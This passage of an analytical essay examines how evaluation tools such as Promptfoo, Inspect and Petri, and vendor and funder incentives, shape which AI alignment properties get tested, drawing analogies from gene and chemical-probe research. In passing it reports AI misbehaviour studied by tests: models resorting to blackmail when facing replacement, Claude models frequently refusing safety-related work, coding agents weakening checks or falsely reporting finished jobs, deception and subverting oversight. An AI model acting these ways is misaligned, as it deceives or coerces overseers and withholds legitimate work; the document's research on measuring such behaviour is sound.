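| Prompt injection | Many tests | AgentDojo, b3, CodeIPI | Not established |
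| Data leaks | Many tests | b3, AgentThreatBench, PersistBench | Not established |
| Toxicity | Many tests | None named | Not established |
| Sycophancy | Finance and medicine only | Sycophancy Eval, PersistBench | Yes |
| Deception | No general test | MASK, InstrumentalEval | Yes |
| Sabotage | Only coding agents that weaken the checks on their work | None named | Yes, in the Dish add-on |
| Resistance to correction | None named | Related tests: Agentic Misalignment, GDM's stealth tests, InstrumentalEval | Shutdown resistance and undermining oversight, in the Dish add-on |

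The Inspect entries test for different behaviors. MASK checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure to lie, while InstrumentalEval looks for strategic deception and self-preservation. Agentic Misalignment places a model in a fictional company that plans to replace it and tests whether it resorts to acts such as blackmail. Petri's entry for deception is based on Anthropic's description of the original version, in which the judge scored every transcript for deception. Three of Petri's cells are open because Meridian Labs' introduction to the tool gives only four of the 38 dimensions as examples.

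Promptfoo therefore has many built-in tests for security and offensive content, but few for whether a model is honest or will accept correction. A team that used only Promptfoo's built-in tests would learn almost nothing about several of the properties that alignment researchers worry about most. Petri concentrates on the properties that Promptfoo mostly leaves out.

Commercial incentives may explain this difference, but so may the tools' different purposes. Promptfoo is mainly for companies that build applications on somebody else's model. Such a company can stop its chatbot from reading other customers' records, but it can't retrain the model to accept being shut down, so it has less use for a test of that. Petri was designed to examine the models themselves. One commercial framework and two free ones are too few to separate these explanations. Inspect's list also has gaps, including sabotage,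 even though UK AISI has no paying customers. Outside contributors supply Inspect's tests, so those gaps probably reflect what researchers have published and shared.

The names of built-in tests are also only a rough guide to what they measure. Promptfoo's "Steering" test checks for the illegal practice of directing home buyers to particular areas because of characteristics such as race, and has nothing to do with altering a model's internal activity. A test can also fail to match its description. Louis Thomson, using an AI system that investigates evaluations, found a flaw in the built-in scorers of Agentic Misalignment and concluded that it fails in one respect to measure what it is meant to. Agentic Misalignment is one of Inspect's closest tests for resistance to correction, so Inspect's coverage of that property is weaker than the table suggests.

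One product can reuse another's built-in tests. Microsoft's *Red Team* describes built-in support for Promptfoo's tests in GenAIScript, a Microsoft tool for writing scripts that use language models. NVIDIA's *View Probes and Other Plugins* explains that the company's NeMo Auditor relies on the probes and detectors of another tool, Garak. OpenAI's guide *Red teaming* directs developers to Promptfoo. Borrowing saves each company from writing hundreds of tests, but products that seem separate may then have the same omissions, and someone using one of them may never have looked at the original list of tests.

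### What happens when users keep the defaults

A long list of tests has little effect if users run only a few of them, so it matters what a tool does when the user has not chosen which tests to run. The three tools handle this differently.

A Promptfoo user who names no tests gets a recommended set called "default". According to Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration*, each plugin generates five tests in English unless the user changes the settings. Promptfoo notes that many models have weaker safety protections in other languages and suggests trying Bengali, Swahili or Javanese, but a user who leaves the language setting alone will test only in English.

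Five is also a small number. If a model misbehaves on one attempt in ten, and the attempts are independent, the chance that five tests all miss it is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

The test would then miss the problem about three times in five, and the user might conclude that it was absent. Promptfoo's standard settings also add versions of each test that try to talk the model out of its safeguards, so the real odds of detection should be better. Even so, a problem on the list can go undetected because the default settings do little testing.

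Petri runs all of its seeds and applies all of its dimensions unless the user selects a subset. This should favour breadth, but a complete run usually takes a few hours and costs a noticeable amount in model fees. Meridian Labs therefore suggests starting with a handful of seeds or a single topic, such as sycophancy. Inspect leaves more of the choice to the user. The first step in the quick-start instructions in UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) is to pick an evaluation from the documentation.

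It is not known how often users keep any of these settings. Researchers could estimate this for Promptfoo by collecting the configuration files that software projects publish with their code and counting how many name their own tests. Public projects may not be typical of companies, however.

The evidence so far is only anecdotal. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026) describes how a practitioner at the cybersecurity firm used Promptfoo. The practitioner chose three tests that suited the exercise instead of accepting the default set, aiming for "complete test coverage of the access control". The choice was sensible, but all three tests came from Promptfoo's built-in list, and they became the standard for completeness. If many users work like this, the built-in list could strongly influence what gets measured even if few of them keep the defaults.

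Genomics suggests how strongly a standard product can influence researchers' choices. Affymetrix and Illumina both offered custom chips, and research consortia later used such services to design chips for particular populations. Yet many laboratories that could afford the 6.0 chip adopted it whatever ancestry they were studying, according to Rajagopalan and Fujimura. Others kept using the 500K because it was cheaper and good enough for their projects. Standard products should have less influence in AI, because a custom chip took considerable work, whereas changing Promptfoo's language setting takes one line of text.

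### Writing a test instead of choosing one

Users can add their own tests to all three tools, which is a good reason to doubt that the built-in lists matter much. In Petri, a user can write a new seed in a few lines of ordinary prose. In Promptfoo, a user can state a rule for the system to follow, supply specific prompts, or write a plugin with its own generator and grader.

Promptfoo illustrates the last option with a test for a kind of deception. The generator has a language model write prompts that might trick an AI system into claiming to be human. The grader scores a reply 1 if it properly identifies itself as coming from an AI and 0 if it claims or implies otherwise. The test takes only a few short paragraphs of plain English, and a user could have it running in minutes, even if Promptfoo's built-in list has no general test for deception.

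Companies also have their own reasons to write tests that bear on alignment. Promptfoo suggests custom rules for requirements from legal, compliance and brand teams, and one of its examples forbids a sales assistant from creating false urgency in emails to clients. A firm might adopt that rule to protect its reputation, but testing for it would also measure a form of honesty.

The objection is weaker for properties that are hard to elicit. A grader can usually tell from a sentence or two whether a chatbot has claimed to be human. A test for resistance to correction has to give the model a task, tools, and a believable sign that a person is about to stop it. The grader then has to distinguish resistance from a reasonable question about the instruction. The framework will run whatever test the user writes, but it can't guarantee that the test measures the intended property. The user of a home-made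 test also has no one else's scores to compare with, so they can't tell whether their result is unusually high.

Users with specialist staff can develop their own tests, as UK AISI has done. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, describes tests of whether models sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory. The institute tested four advanced models and confirmed no cases of sabotage, but two Claude models frequently refused to help with safety-related work, which would also matter to a laboratory that relied on them. According to Anthropic, Petri was a major part of how the institute tested for sabotage, so its staff were extending a free tool rather than starting from nothing. Other users benefit from a custom test only if they hear about it, and in June 2026 the Inspect index listed no test named for sabotage.

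Most users also have to know that something is missing before they can write a test for it. The scientists in Riggs and von Hippel's study who modified their own instruments knew this because they needed a measurement for their research and could not make it. Staff at a company that installs a customer-service chatbot are likely to notice a leak or an insult because customers complain. But customers may be satisfied with a model that tells them what they want to hear, and then no complaint would prompt the staff to test for it. Built-in lists of tests probably have the most influence on users who would be willing to test for a property but have never thought of it.

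The lists can at least change quickly. Affymetrix moved from the 500K chip to the 6.0 in about a year and a half. Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seeds when it released Petri in October 2025. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios in January, and by May the tool had its present collection of more than 170. Adding a test for a neglected property takes little more than writing it and persuading the maintainers to include it, so a gap can close within months once someone with the necessary skill decides it matters.

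## How cheap and easy tools draw research towards some properties

A team may know that an alignment test is missing and still decide not to write it, because its members could spend that time running existing tests. Cheap tools can influence that decision even if everyone agrees that the neglected property matters.

### A laboratory with 100 units to spend

In this invented example, a laboratory has 100 units of money and can study two alignment properties. A study of property A is worth 5, and a study of property B is worth 8. Each study costs 20, so the laboratory can afford five. It spends all its money on B, because five studies of B are worth 40 and five studies of A are worth only 25.

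A vendor then releases a tool that cuts the cost of studying A to 5. The laboratory can now run twenty studies of A, worth 100 in total, so it stops studying B. B matters as much as before and costs no more to study, but each unit of money spent on A now buys 1 unit of value instead of 0.25, while each unit spent on B still buys 0.4. A smaller cost reduction would also have made A the better return, as long as it brought the cost of a study below 12.5.

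This assumes that the twentieth study of A is as useful as the first. If only the first four have any value, the laboratory does best by running four studies each of A and B, and B loses only one of its five studies. But the laboratory has to notice that it has learned all it can about A. If its funders count finished studies, it may run twenty studies of A anyway and produce half as much value as it did before the tool existed.

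| Situation | Studies of A | Studies of B | Total worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cost 20 | 0 | 5 | 40 |
| A costs 5 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| A costs 5, but only the first four studies of A have value | 4 | 4 | 52 |
| The same, but the laboratory keeps studying A | 20 | 0 | 20 |

A cheap tool for studying property A can also free up money for studying B, the neglected property. Suppose a regulator requires four studies of A. Without the tool, they cost 80 units and leave enough of the budget for one study of B. With the tool, they cost 20 and leave enough for four studies of B.

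It is hard to check any of this against alignment research because there is no agreed list of alignment properties. Biologists, by contrast, have used a full list of human genes to find out which ones they neglect.

### Why biologists study some genes and ignore others

Humans have about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, and most research concentrates on a small share of them. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) used 430 physical, chemical and biological features, such as a gene's length and how much of its product appears in different tissues, to predict how many papers each gene had received. Their predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.64 with the real one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Just 15 of the features predicted the ranking almost as well, and biologists had already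 suspected that all 15 made genes easier or harder to study with traditional methods.

Adding the year of a gene's first paper to the model raised the correlation to 0.75. Genes that biologists had reported by 1991 were 16% of the total but accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. The team predicted how much the NIH spent on each gene with a correlation of 0.70, and adding thousands of features about known links to disease raised this only to 0.73.

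Genes that are easy to study may get more attention partly because they are more important, since a protein that is abundant in many tissues probably does something useful. Stoeger and colleagues found that the most studied genes were roughly three to five times more likely to show certain signs of importance, such as a link to a human trait. But the gap in attention between the most and least studied genes was about thirteenfold, so importance does not seem to explain the whole gap.

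Newer methods measure nearly every gene in one experiment, so a neglected gene costs nothing extra to measure, but the neglect has continued. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, 2024) examined 148 studies of gene activity that had detected changes in 18,295 genes. The studies' titles and abstracts mentioned only 161 of those genes, which tended to be genes biologists already knew well. Researchers mostly dropped the neglected genes after measuring them, when they chose what to write about.

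Richardson and colleagues then tested 45 factors that earlier work had proposed as explanations, and found that 33 were associated with which genes researchers chose to highlight in at least one type of experiment. The most informative yes-or-no factor was whether a laboratory could get a plasmid for the gene from the Addgene catalogue. A plasmid is a small ring of DNA that biologists use to carry a gene into cells. This association may show that available tools attract research, but the researchers suggest that it may instead reflect groups making plasmids for genes they already study. Many of the 45 factors are also correlated with one another.

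Something similar could happen with AI tests that score many properties at once. A team that uses Petri, for instance, has to decide which of the tool's many scores to investigate and report. Teams may fall back on familiar properties when they make that choice, but this is conjecture.

### Proteins with and without chemical probes

The strongest evidence that tools attract research comes from nuclear receptors, a family of proteins that started out on fairly equal terms as research subjects. These proteins switch genes on or off when a small molecule, such as a hormone, binds to them. Humans have 48, and scientists discovered about 30 in the mid-1990s without knowing what they did. Drug companies thought that many of them could be targets for new medicines, so they tried to make a chemical probe for every one. A chemical probe is a molecule that activates or blocks a particular protein so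 that researchers can see what changes. The companies succeeded with some receptors and failed with others.

Isserlin, Bader and colleagues (2011), in *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade*, counted how often each receptor in a family of 48 appeared in the literature. The 19 most popular receptors in 2009 all had chemical probes, but only two of the other 29 had a high-quality one. Links to disease had attracted the early interest, and probes seemed to matter more later. Publications about a receptor tended to increase, relative to the rest of the family, around the time its probe came out. The probes associated with heavy research were good ones that anybody could buy, and a description of a suitable molecule in a paper was not enough.

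Isserlin and colleagues acknowledge they cannot separate causation from correlation. The companies tried to cover the whole family, so they were not just making probes for receptors that were already popular. But a receptor that readily binds a small molecule may be easier to study in other ways, and suppliers may prefer to stock probes they expect to sell.

Research can also be very concentrated where good tools are rare. Ion channels are proteins that let charged particles through cell membranes, and in 2009 few of them had a selective probe. A tenth of the channels still received half of the research attention, which mostly followed links to disease. A gap in AI measurement is therefore weak evidence of vendor influence unless something connects the gap to vendors' tools.

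Good tools are also more common for subjects that have already received a lot of attention. In *Objective, Quantitative, Data-Driven Assessment of Chemical Probes*, Antolin, Tym and colleagues (2018) looked for probes for 188 genes that help to drive cancer. They found a known binding compound for 73 of the genes, but only 25 (13% of the 188) had one that met minimum standards for potency, selectivity and activity in cells. The figure for all human proteins was 1.2%, and the researchers attribute the difference to the long history of work on many of the cancer genes. Effort did not always produce a good probe. Public databases listed 1,560 active compounds for a protein called JAK1, but none met the standards on the available data.

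Poor tools can also remain popular. Antolin and colleagues reported that biologists still widely used the compound LY294002, even though researchers had pointed out in reviews that it was weak and affected too many proteins.

According to *The era of high-quality chemical probes*, developing a probe costs more than $2 million on average. A laboratory that wants to study a protein that has no probe may have to raise that money before its first proper experiment, while one studying a popular protein can order a probe from a supplier. This difference in cost is far larger than the one between A and B in the invented example.

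### Difficulty, careers and funding

The difficulty of studying certain genes could explain the pattern without any influence from tools. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* (Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) compared publication counts for 17,353 genes with the genes' activity, evolutionary age and spread across tissues. Converted from a logarithmic scale, the results imply that a gene one standard deviation above average in activity had about 62% more publications, and a gene one standard deviation younger than average had about 17% fewer, with the other two properties held constant in each case.

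These results would make sense if researchers tend to study genes that are easier to work with. An active gene is easier to detect, and a young one may have no counterpart in laboratory animals. But Eswaran and colleagues only discuss tools, careers and funding, and did not measure them. We therefore cannot tell from their analysis whether an active gene attracts research because it is easy to detect or because its activity once led somebody to make a good antibody for it.

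Career incentives are another plausible cause. Isserlin and colleagues argue that grant reviewers want preliminary results and a clear link to existing knowledge, which are hard to provide for a protein that nobody has studied. Working out what such a protein does can also take more time than a doctoral student or an academic without tenure has. Money meant for unusual research doesn't seem to fix this. Stoeger and colleagues found that NIH grants for exploratory and innovative work showed nearly the same imbalance as usual, in which 5% of genes account for half of the publications.

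Fear of being ignored is a weaker explanation for why researchers dropped obscure genes from their abstracts. Richardson and colleagues found that papers about less popular genes have tended to receive more citations since 2001. They found no significant citation advantage or penalty in genome-wide studies, so researchers had little to gain by leaving those genes out.

Together, the gene studies make it likely that tools influence which genes biologists study, but they don't show how much of the neglect would remain if every gene had equally good tools.

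### When a tool suddenly becomes cheaper

Sudden changes in access to a tool give better evidence about cause. In November 2010, Microsoft launched Kinect, a motion-sensing camera for its Xbox games console. Within a week, a Spanish student had written software that let other devices use it. Researchers in motion sensing had been paying $10,000 to $20,000 for some of their cameras and writing complicated code to interpret the images. Kinect cost $150 and did much of the interpretation itself.

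In *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, Furman and Teodoridis (2020) compared people who published on motion sensing with similar researchers who did not, before and after the launch. The motion-sensing group then published more and worked on a wider range of subjects. The effect was strongest among newcomers to the field. For example, one researcher who had worked on sound waves began using audio and video to detect seizures in infants.

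This is the opposite of what happened in the invented laboratory, but it is only partly reassuring. Furman and Teodoridis counted researchers as newcomers if they had started publishing on motion sensing, so the newcomers' subjects were bound to change somewhat. They also measured variety within each person's work. If hundreds of researchers all add motion sensing to what they already do, each person's work becomes more varied, but the field as a whole may become less so.

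The study also cannot show how much Kinect's low price mattered, because Kinect automated difficult work as well. Furman and Teodoridis think the automation was more important, since a camera was a small part of an established laboratory's costs, but they accept that the price may have encouraged outsiders to experiment.

Genetically engineered mice come closer to a test of how cost affects research. The chemical company DuPont held patents on two methods of engineering mice, Cre-lox and Onco. The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) explains that academics who wanted these mice had to get expensive licences and report to DuPont every year. Agreements between DuPont and the NIH in 1998 and 1999 replaced these requirements with a one-page form and a small fee. The agreements did not affect mice made by the more common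 knock-out method.

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) used this difference as a natural experiment. After the agreements, papers that cited the original Cre-lox and Onco research introduced more new keywords, while the rate for knock-out mice kept falling. Most of the additional citations came from researchers who were new to those mice. Cheaper access therefore seems to have widened the research done with a tool. But the fees, reporting duties and paperwork all changed together, so even this study does not isolate the effect of price.

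A tool can also help a whole university and still change the balance between subjects. *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science* (Aldighieri and Malpassi, 2026) tracked the arrival of early computers at 184 American universities. In the physical and social sciences, publications rose by about 31% in subfields that had relied heavily on calculation by hand, and by about 17% in those that had relied on it very little. Simulation and work on methods took up a larger share of research, and empirical work a smaller one. The invented laboratory had a fixed budget, so it could not show this kind of overall growth, but in practice a neglected property might receive more study than before and still fall further behind.

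### What AI evaluations cover

There is much less evidence about AI. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), the most extensive survey of what AI evaluations cover, examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. The researchers wanted to cover more than model behaviour, so their seven subjects include environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data, as well as bias, sensitive content and privacy. Only some of these are alignment properties.

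The researchers scored each report from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for an evaluation described in enough detail to understand properly. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' averaged 2.64. Part of that gap probably exists because the researchers found the outside studies by searching for these subjects. The differences between subjects are more useful here. Sensitive content, such as hate speech, received the most consistent attention, while only 8% of developers' reports covered data and moderation labour at all.

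Ease of measurement may be one reason for the focus on sensitive content. In ten interviews with people from organisations that develop models, one person said that sensitive content was easier to define and measure than the other subjects, and another called designing new frameworks "incredibly time consuming". But interviewees also said that companies worry about offensive output because it harms their reputation. Measuring sensitive content is therefore both easier and more useful to customers, and the survey cannot separate the effects of these two factors.

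Ease alone does not ensure that developers will report a property. They had shown that they could report environmental impact, and then largely stopped. Reports on the five models released in the second quarter of 2022 averaged 2.0 out of 3 for this, compared with 0.18 for the 11 models released in the third quarter of 2025. One interviewee said that the environment had become "a touchy subject", which a cheaper tool would be unlikely to change. The survey counts what developers report, which may be less than they measure.

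### What AI evaluations cost

Human judgement is one of the larger costs that a tool cannot always remove. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that tests of advanced models depend increasingly on scarce experts. In their model, the power of a test item to tell models apart is

*d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)*

where *θ* is the item's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the best models, and *z* is how far the item has leaked or developers have trained for it. The function *φ* is highest when difficulty and ability are equal. As models improve, testers therefore need harder items, and fewer people can write them.

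The pay data cover more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, they earned 15 to 25% more per hour for AI training and evaluation work than in their main jobs. The premium for the hardest quarter of tasks was about 28 percentage points higher than for the easiest. The data come from micro1, a company that supplies this kind of labour and benefits if customers believe the labour is scarce. Hourly pay is also a poor guide to the price of a complete test, and the model is built on the assumption that costs rise faster and faster as difficulty increases.

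Not all alignment tests need this expertise. Most people can tell when a chatbot overpraises a bad poem, and a second model can often grade the responses. Deciding whether a coding agent has covertly sabotaged safety research takes someone who understands the research. If teams choose tests partly by cost, they will tend to measure flattery before sabotage, though this is conjecture.

Length adds to the cost of testing agents. A simple question needs one reply, but an agent may take many steps and usually has to process everything that has happened so far before taking the next. If each step adds *k* units of text, then *n* steps require the model to process

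*k(1 + 2 + … + n) = kn(n + 1)/2*

units in total. For a conversation of 30 turns, Petri's usual limit, this comes to 465 times as much text as a single turn. Many providers charge less for text that a model has already processed, so the bill rises less steeply. But building the setting, repeating the test and checking the grader all cost money too.

Sabotage and resistance to correction often need this kind of test, whereas simple forms of sycophancy show up in one or two replies. The costs should matter most to universities and small companies, though tools can reduce their disadvantage. Petri automates much of the work, which makes some of the expensive properties much cheaper to study. A free tool like this could draw research towards properties that commercial products leave out.

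None of the studies described here isolates the effect of a tool's price on which alignment properties people measure. Researchers would need a case where a vendor changed a product's price but not its tests, for example by making a paid framework free. They could then compare the properties it covers with similar ones it omits, much as Murray and colleagues compared the two kinds of patented mice with the knock-outs. They would also have to count studies of the omitted properties directly, since the number could fall, stay the same or grow more slowly than the rest.

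## How customers and funders influence what evaluation companies build

An evaluation company has to pay people to write tests and maintain them as AI models change. The money comes from customers, investors or grantmakers, who are often not the people harmed when a model misbehaves. As a result, there may be nobody willing to pay to measure a property even if it matters a great deal.

### From a customer's losses to a built-in test

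Suppose a shop has a chatbot on its website, and each year there is a 2% chance that the chatbot leaks customer records, which would cost the shop $1 million. A testing product that halves the risk saves the shop an average of $10,000 a year, so the shop should be willing to pay up to that much. In general, a test is worth about

*v = r × s × L*

a year to its buyer, where *r* is the reduction in the yearly chance of a failure, *L* is the total harm from the failure, and *s* is the share of that harm that falls on the buyer. If the shop bears the whole cost of a leak, *s* is 1. If the chatbot instead flatters users into bad decisions, the users bear most of the harm and *s* is close to zero. The shop might even lose money by fixing the problem, since people may enjoy the flattery and come back.

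Some products clearly aim to prevent losses to the buyer. Apollo Research, which tests advanced models for dangerous behaviour, now also sells a monitor for coding agents. *Announcing Watcher Live* promotes it as a way to prevent data leaks, deleted code repositories and service outages. The company says the monitor catches 93% of high-severity failures and raises false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless actions.

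But the same product also covers some alignment properties. A recruitment notice, *Apollo Research is hiring across Watcher product engineering*, lists deception, overclaiming and subversion of oversight among the product's targets. These can cost the buyer money too. If a coding agent falsely reports that it has finished a job, the company using it pays for the mistake. Commercial demand may therefore support tests of whether an agent is honest with the customer more than tests of whether it is honest with other people on the customer's behalf. This is conjecture, based on whom each kind of dishonesty would harm.

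### OpenAI buys Promptfoo

Promptfoo shows how this works in a company with many large customers. Ian Webster began writing it in his spare time while leading language-model engineering at Discord, a chat service, because ordinary security scanners could not handle problems such as prompt injection. According to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, Promptfoo reported by July 2025 that more than 125,000 developers used its free framework and over 30 Fortune 500 companies ran its paid platform. Its customers were in retail, telecoms, financial services and media.

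Promptfoo's built-in tests for telephone companies and for risky investment advice fit those customers well. This suggests that demand influenced which tests the company built, but it could have written the tests first and used them to attract customers. Only records of its product decisions could show which came first.

In March 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo for an undisclosed sum. Webster and D'Angelo report in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that, by then, more than 350,000 developers had used the tool, 130,000 were using it each month, and teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500 relied on it. That is more than 125 companies, but the figure is not comparable with the earlier figure of 30, which counted only companies running the paid platform. Promptfoo had 23 employees, so a small group had considerable influence over the tests available to very large firms.

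OpenAI wanted Promptfoo's technology for Frontier, its platform for building and running AI agents inside companies. In *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo*, OpenAI (2026) said it would build automated testing into Frontier. It named the risks of prompt injection, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), data leaks, misuse of tools, and agents that break company policy. It did not list sycophancy or resistance to correction, although a customer could write a policy that covers them.

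Putting the tests inside the platform could lead companies to measure more, because some of Frontier's customers might otherwise have tested very little. It could also make Promptfoo's choices more influential, because those customers would no longer have to find and compare testing tools. Neither effect has been documented.

On June 3, OpenAI (2026) told customers in *Moving from OpenAI Evals to Promptfoo* that it was winding down its own evaluation product, Evals, and recommended Promptfoo as the replacement. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, existing evaluations would become read-only on October 31 and the service would close on November 30. Customers have to recreate their tests by hand. The closure removes one alternative to Promptfoo, but customers who switch also gain a large set of ready-made tests, so someone who had only checked an agent's answers for accuracy might now also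 test how it responds to attacks.

OpenAI and Promptfoo's founders promised to keep the project open source, and so far they have. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) found that on November 9 the code still had an MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and modify it. The latest release was two weeks old, and developers had changed the code that day. The free edition is limited to 10,000 probes a month. About 27,000 users had starred Promptfoo on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, compared with about 3,200 for the UK government's Inspect, though stars are bookmarks and show interest more than use.

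The licence protects the code that Promptfoo has already published, but it does not require OpenAI to add tests that its customers do not want, or to improve the free tool as quickly as the version inside Frontier. There is no evidence that OpenAI has removed or refused a test for commercial reasons. The project's history is public, so researchers could look for a change in direction by comparing the tests added before and after March 2026.

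### Evaluators that need revenue

Nonprofit evaluators are also under pressure to find customers. Apollo had operated under a nonprofit sponsor, but in January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) said that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet at scale as a nonprofit. It raised money from investors and set up a separate product team, which started with monitoring coding agents.

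In *The case for AGI safety products*, Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, says he believes that some products can make advanced AI safer and also make a profit. But he warns that a company may get "pulled sideways". For example, it might start by selling safety evaluations to AI developers, find that they will pay more for capability tests or training environments, and move its staff to that work. Or it might find too few AI developers to support the business and redesign its product for ordinary companies with different problems.

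Each change could be reasonable. More revenue could pay for more safety research, and building a monitor for everyday failures might help the company learn to catch rarer ones. Hobbhahn acknowledges that it is very hard to tell whether such arguments are true or excuses. Apollo has reserved two seats on its planned larger board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. It is too early to know how well this addresses the problem.

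Some research is unlikely to find a customer. Hobbhahn puts almost all theoretical safety work and most AI governance work in this category, and thinks it belongs in nonprofits, governments or small teams protected from the need to make a profit. If a new alignment property needs theoretical work before anyone can test for it, a commercial vendor is unlikely to pay for that work.

Grants can pay for work that customers won't, but funders have priorities too. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, invited proposals to improve evaluations of what AI systems can do. It reasoned that developers and governments planned to act once models reached particular capability thresholds, so they would need accurate tests of those capabilities. This reasoning is sensible, but it directs money towards capabilities and away from properties the thresholds don't cover, such as sycophancy.

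Project grants can also leave gaps in evaluation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) looked at organisations that could assess AI systems used in Africa. Two of them, Sunbird and Lelapa, had shown that project grants could produce high-quality evaluations. But no organisation publicly documented having all three of a permanent evaluation team, dedicated computing power and a multi-year mandate. Kenya's AI safety institute came closest, lacking only the computing power. A project grant can pay for a test of one model, but if the model changes after the grant ends, there may be no money to test it again.

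Laws can create customers. As *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) explains, Illinois now requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with a law on catastrophic risk. This guarantees auditors some income, but the law also determines what they have to check. A developer can meet this requirement without paying anyone to measure whether its chatbot flatters people.

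### Why developers may matter more than vendors

Most published evaluations of advanced models come from the companies that built them. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examined 75 public system cards, which describe a model and the tests it went through. The paper traced each evaluation cited in them to the evaluator and the evaluator's funders. Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68% were internal. Outsiders carried out the other 165 or so, slightly more than two per card on average.

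The same outside evaluators often worked with several developers, and some received money from developers they helped to evaluate. In the rest of the funding, a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources recurred more often than expected if the money had been allocated by chance.

If developers carry out two-thirds of the evaluations, their own priorities could explain many of the gaps without any influence from vendors, but the evidence for this is limited. The map includes only disclosed evaluations and funding, and a simple count gives a quick check the same weight as a long investigation. An internal evaluation may also use outside software, such as Inspect or Petri, so the 68% does not measure how often developers chose the tests themselves.

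System cards also leave out most of Promptfoo's market. A bank that builds a chatbot on another company's model, for example, does not normally publish one. Vendors could therefore have little influence on how the leading developers test their models but much more on how thousands of other companies test their applications.

Developers also have a good deal of control over outside evaluations. OpenAI's safety framework provides for third-party tests of dangerous capabilities only if the company decides that a release warrants them, and only "when available and feasible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework 25% for its commitment to having outsiders replicate evaluations. Brundage and colleagues describe a market in which only a few developers volunteer for testing, which is done by a small number of specialised private firms and government agencies.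 An evaluator with so few potential customers may find it hard to insist on measuring something that none of them wants measured. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, adds that developers can boost particular findings by deciding who gets access to a model and what to feature in a system card.

OpenAI has recently let outsiders examine some of its own choices. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will spend six weeks reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, including how well they capture deception and manipulation. A good review of scope could show whether OpenAI's own priorities have left gaps in what it measures.

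OpenAI still sets the terms of the arrangement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Two of the four assessors have commercial interests in the field. Apollo's monitor works with OpenAI's coding agent, so Apollo has a business reason to stay on good terms with the company it is assessing. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

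### Conflicts of interest in leaderboards and private tests

When a developer pays the organisation that evaluates it, the developer may get a better score than it deserves. The money may also influence which properties the organisation measures, but most of the evidence concerns scores.

The best-known dispute is about Arena's leaderboard. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues documented that Meta privately tested 27 variants of its models on Arena before releasing Llama 4. In their simulations, testing 20 variants raised the expected best score by about 50 points (recounted in Dave, Truong and colleagues, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, 2026).

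The reason is partly statistical. Every score contains some random error, and a developer that keeps only its highest score will tend to keep a lucky one. If *N* variants are equally good, with true quality *μ* and random errors of typical size *σ*, the expected best score is approximately

*μ + σ√(2 ln N)*

when *N* is large. The formula overstates the effect for small numbers, but even with 20 variants the best score would on average be about 1.9*σ* too high. In practice some variants really are better than others, so part of the increase may be deserved. Arena disputed the criticism, replying that any developer could test unreleased models and that the tests helped developers find the version people liked best.

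Neither side's argument is about which properties Arena measures. Private testing did not change the question Arena asked its voters. It could have an indirect effect if developers spent more time on pleasing voters and less on other properties, but the number of variants they tested does not show that they did.

Scale AI sells training data to developers and also ranks models on its SEAL leaderboards, using questions it keeps secret. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* points out that Scale ranked models from OpenAI and Cohere, which were also its customers. In June 2025, Meta bought a large minority stake in Scale, so any Scale ranking that includes Meta's models covers the products of a part-owner.

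*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* also describes an experiment on what could go wrong even if such a company acted in good faith. Two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stood in for the staff of two data companies. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a new model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then compared the two new models' replies to 805 questions.

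GPT-4o preferred the model trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude preferred that model only 39.1% of the time. Changing the judge moved the result by more than 11 percentage points, even though no questions had leaked. Human annotators may behave differently, and judges can differ in taste without being unfair. Because the set of questions was fixed, the experiment shows an effect on scores, not on what gets measured. The researchers argue that a company could influence what gets measured by designing its questions around a client's strengths, but they do not show that Scale did so.

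The clearest evidence that a developer's money can affect what gets measured is FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems made by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI explains in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it approached several potential funders before partnering with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 questions. It can see all the questions and solutions except for 50 that Epoch holds back.

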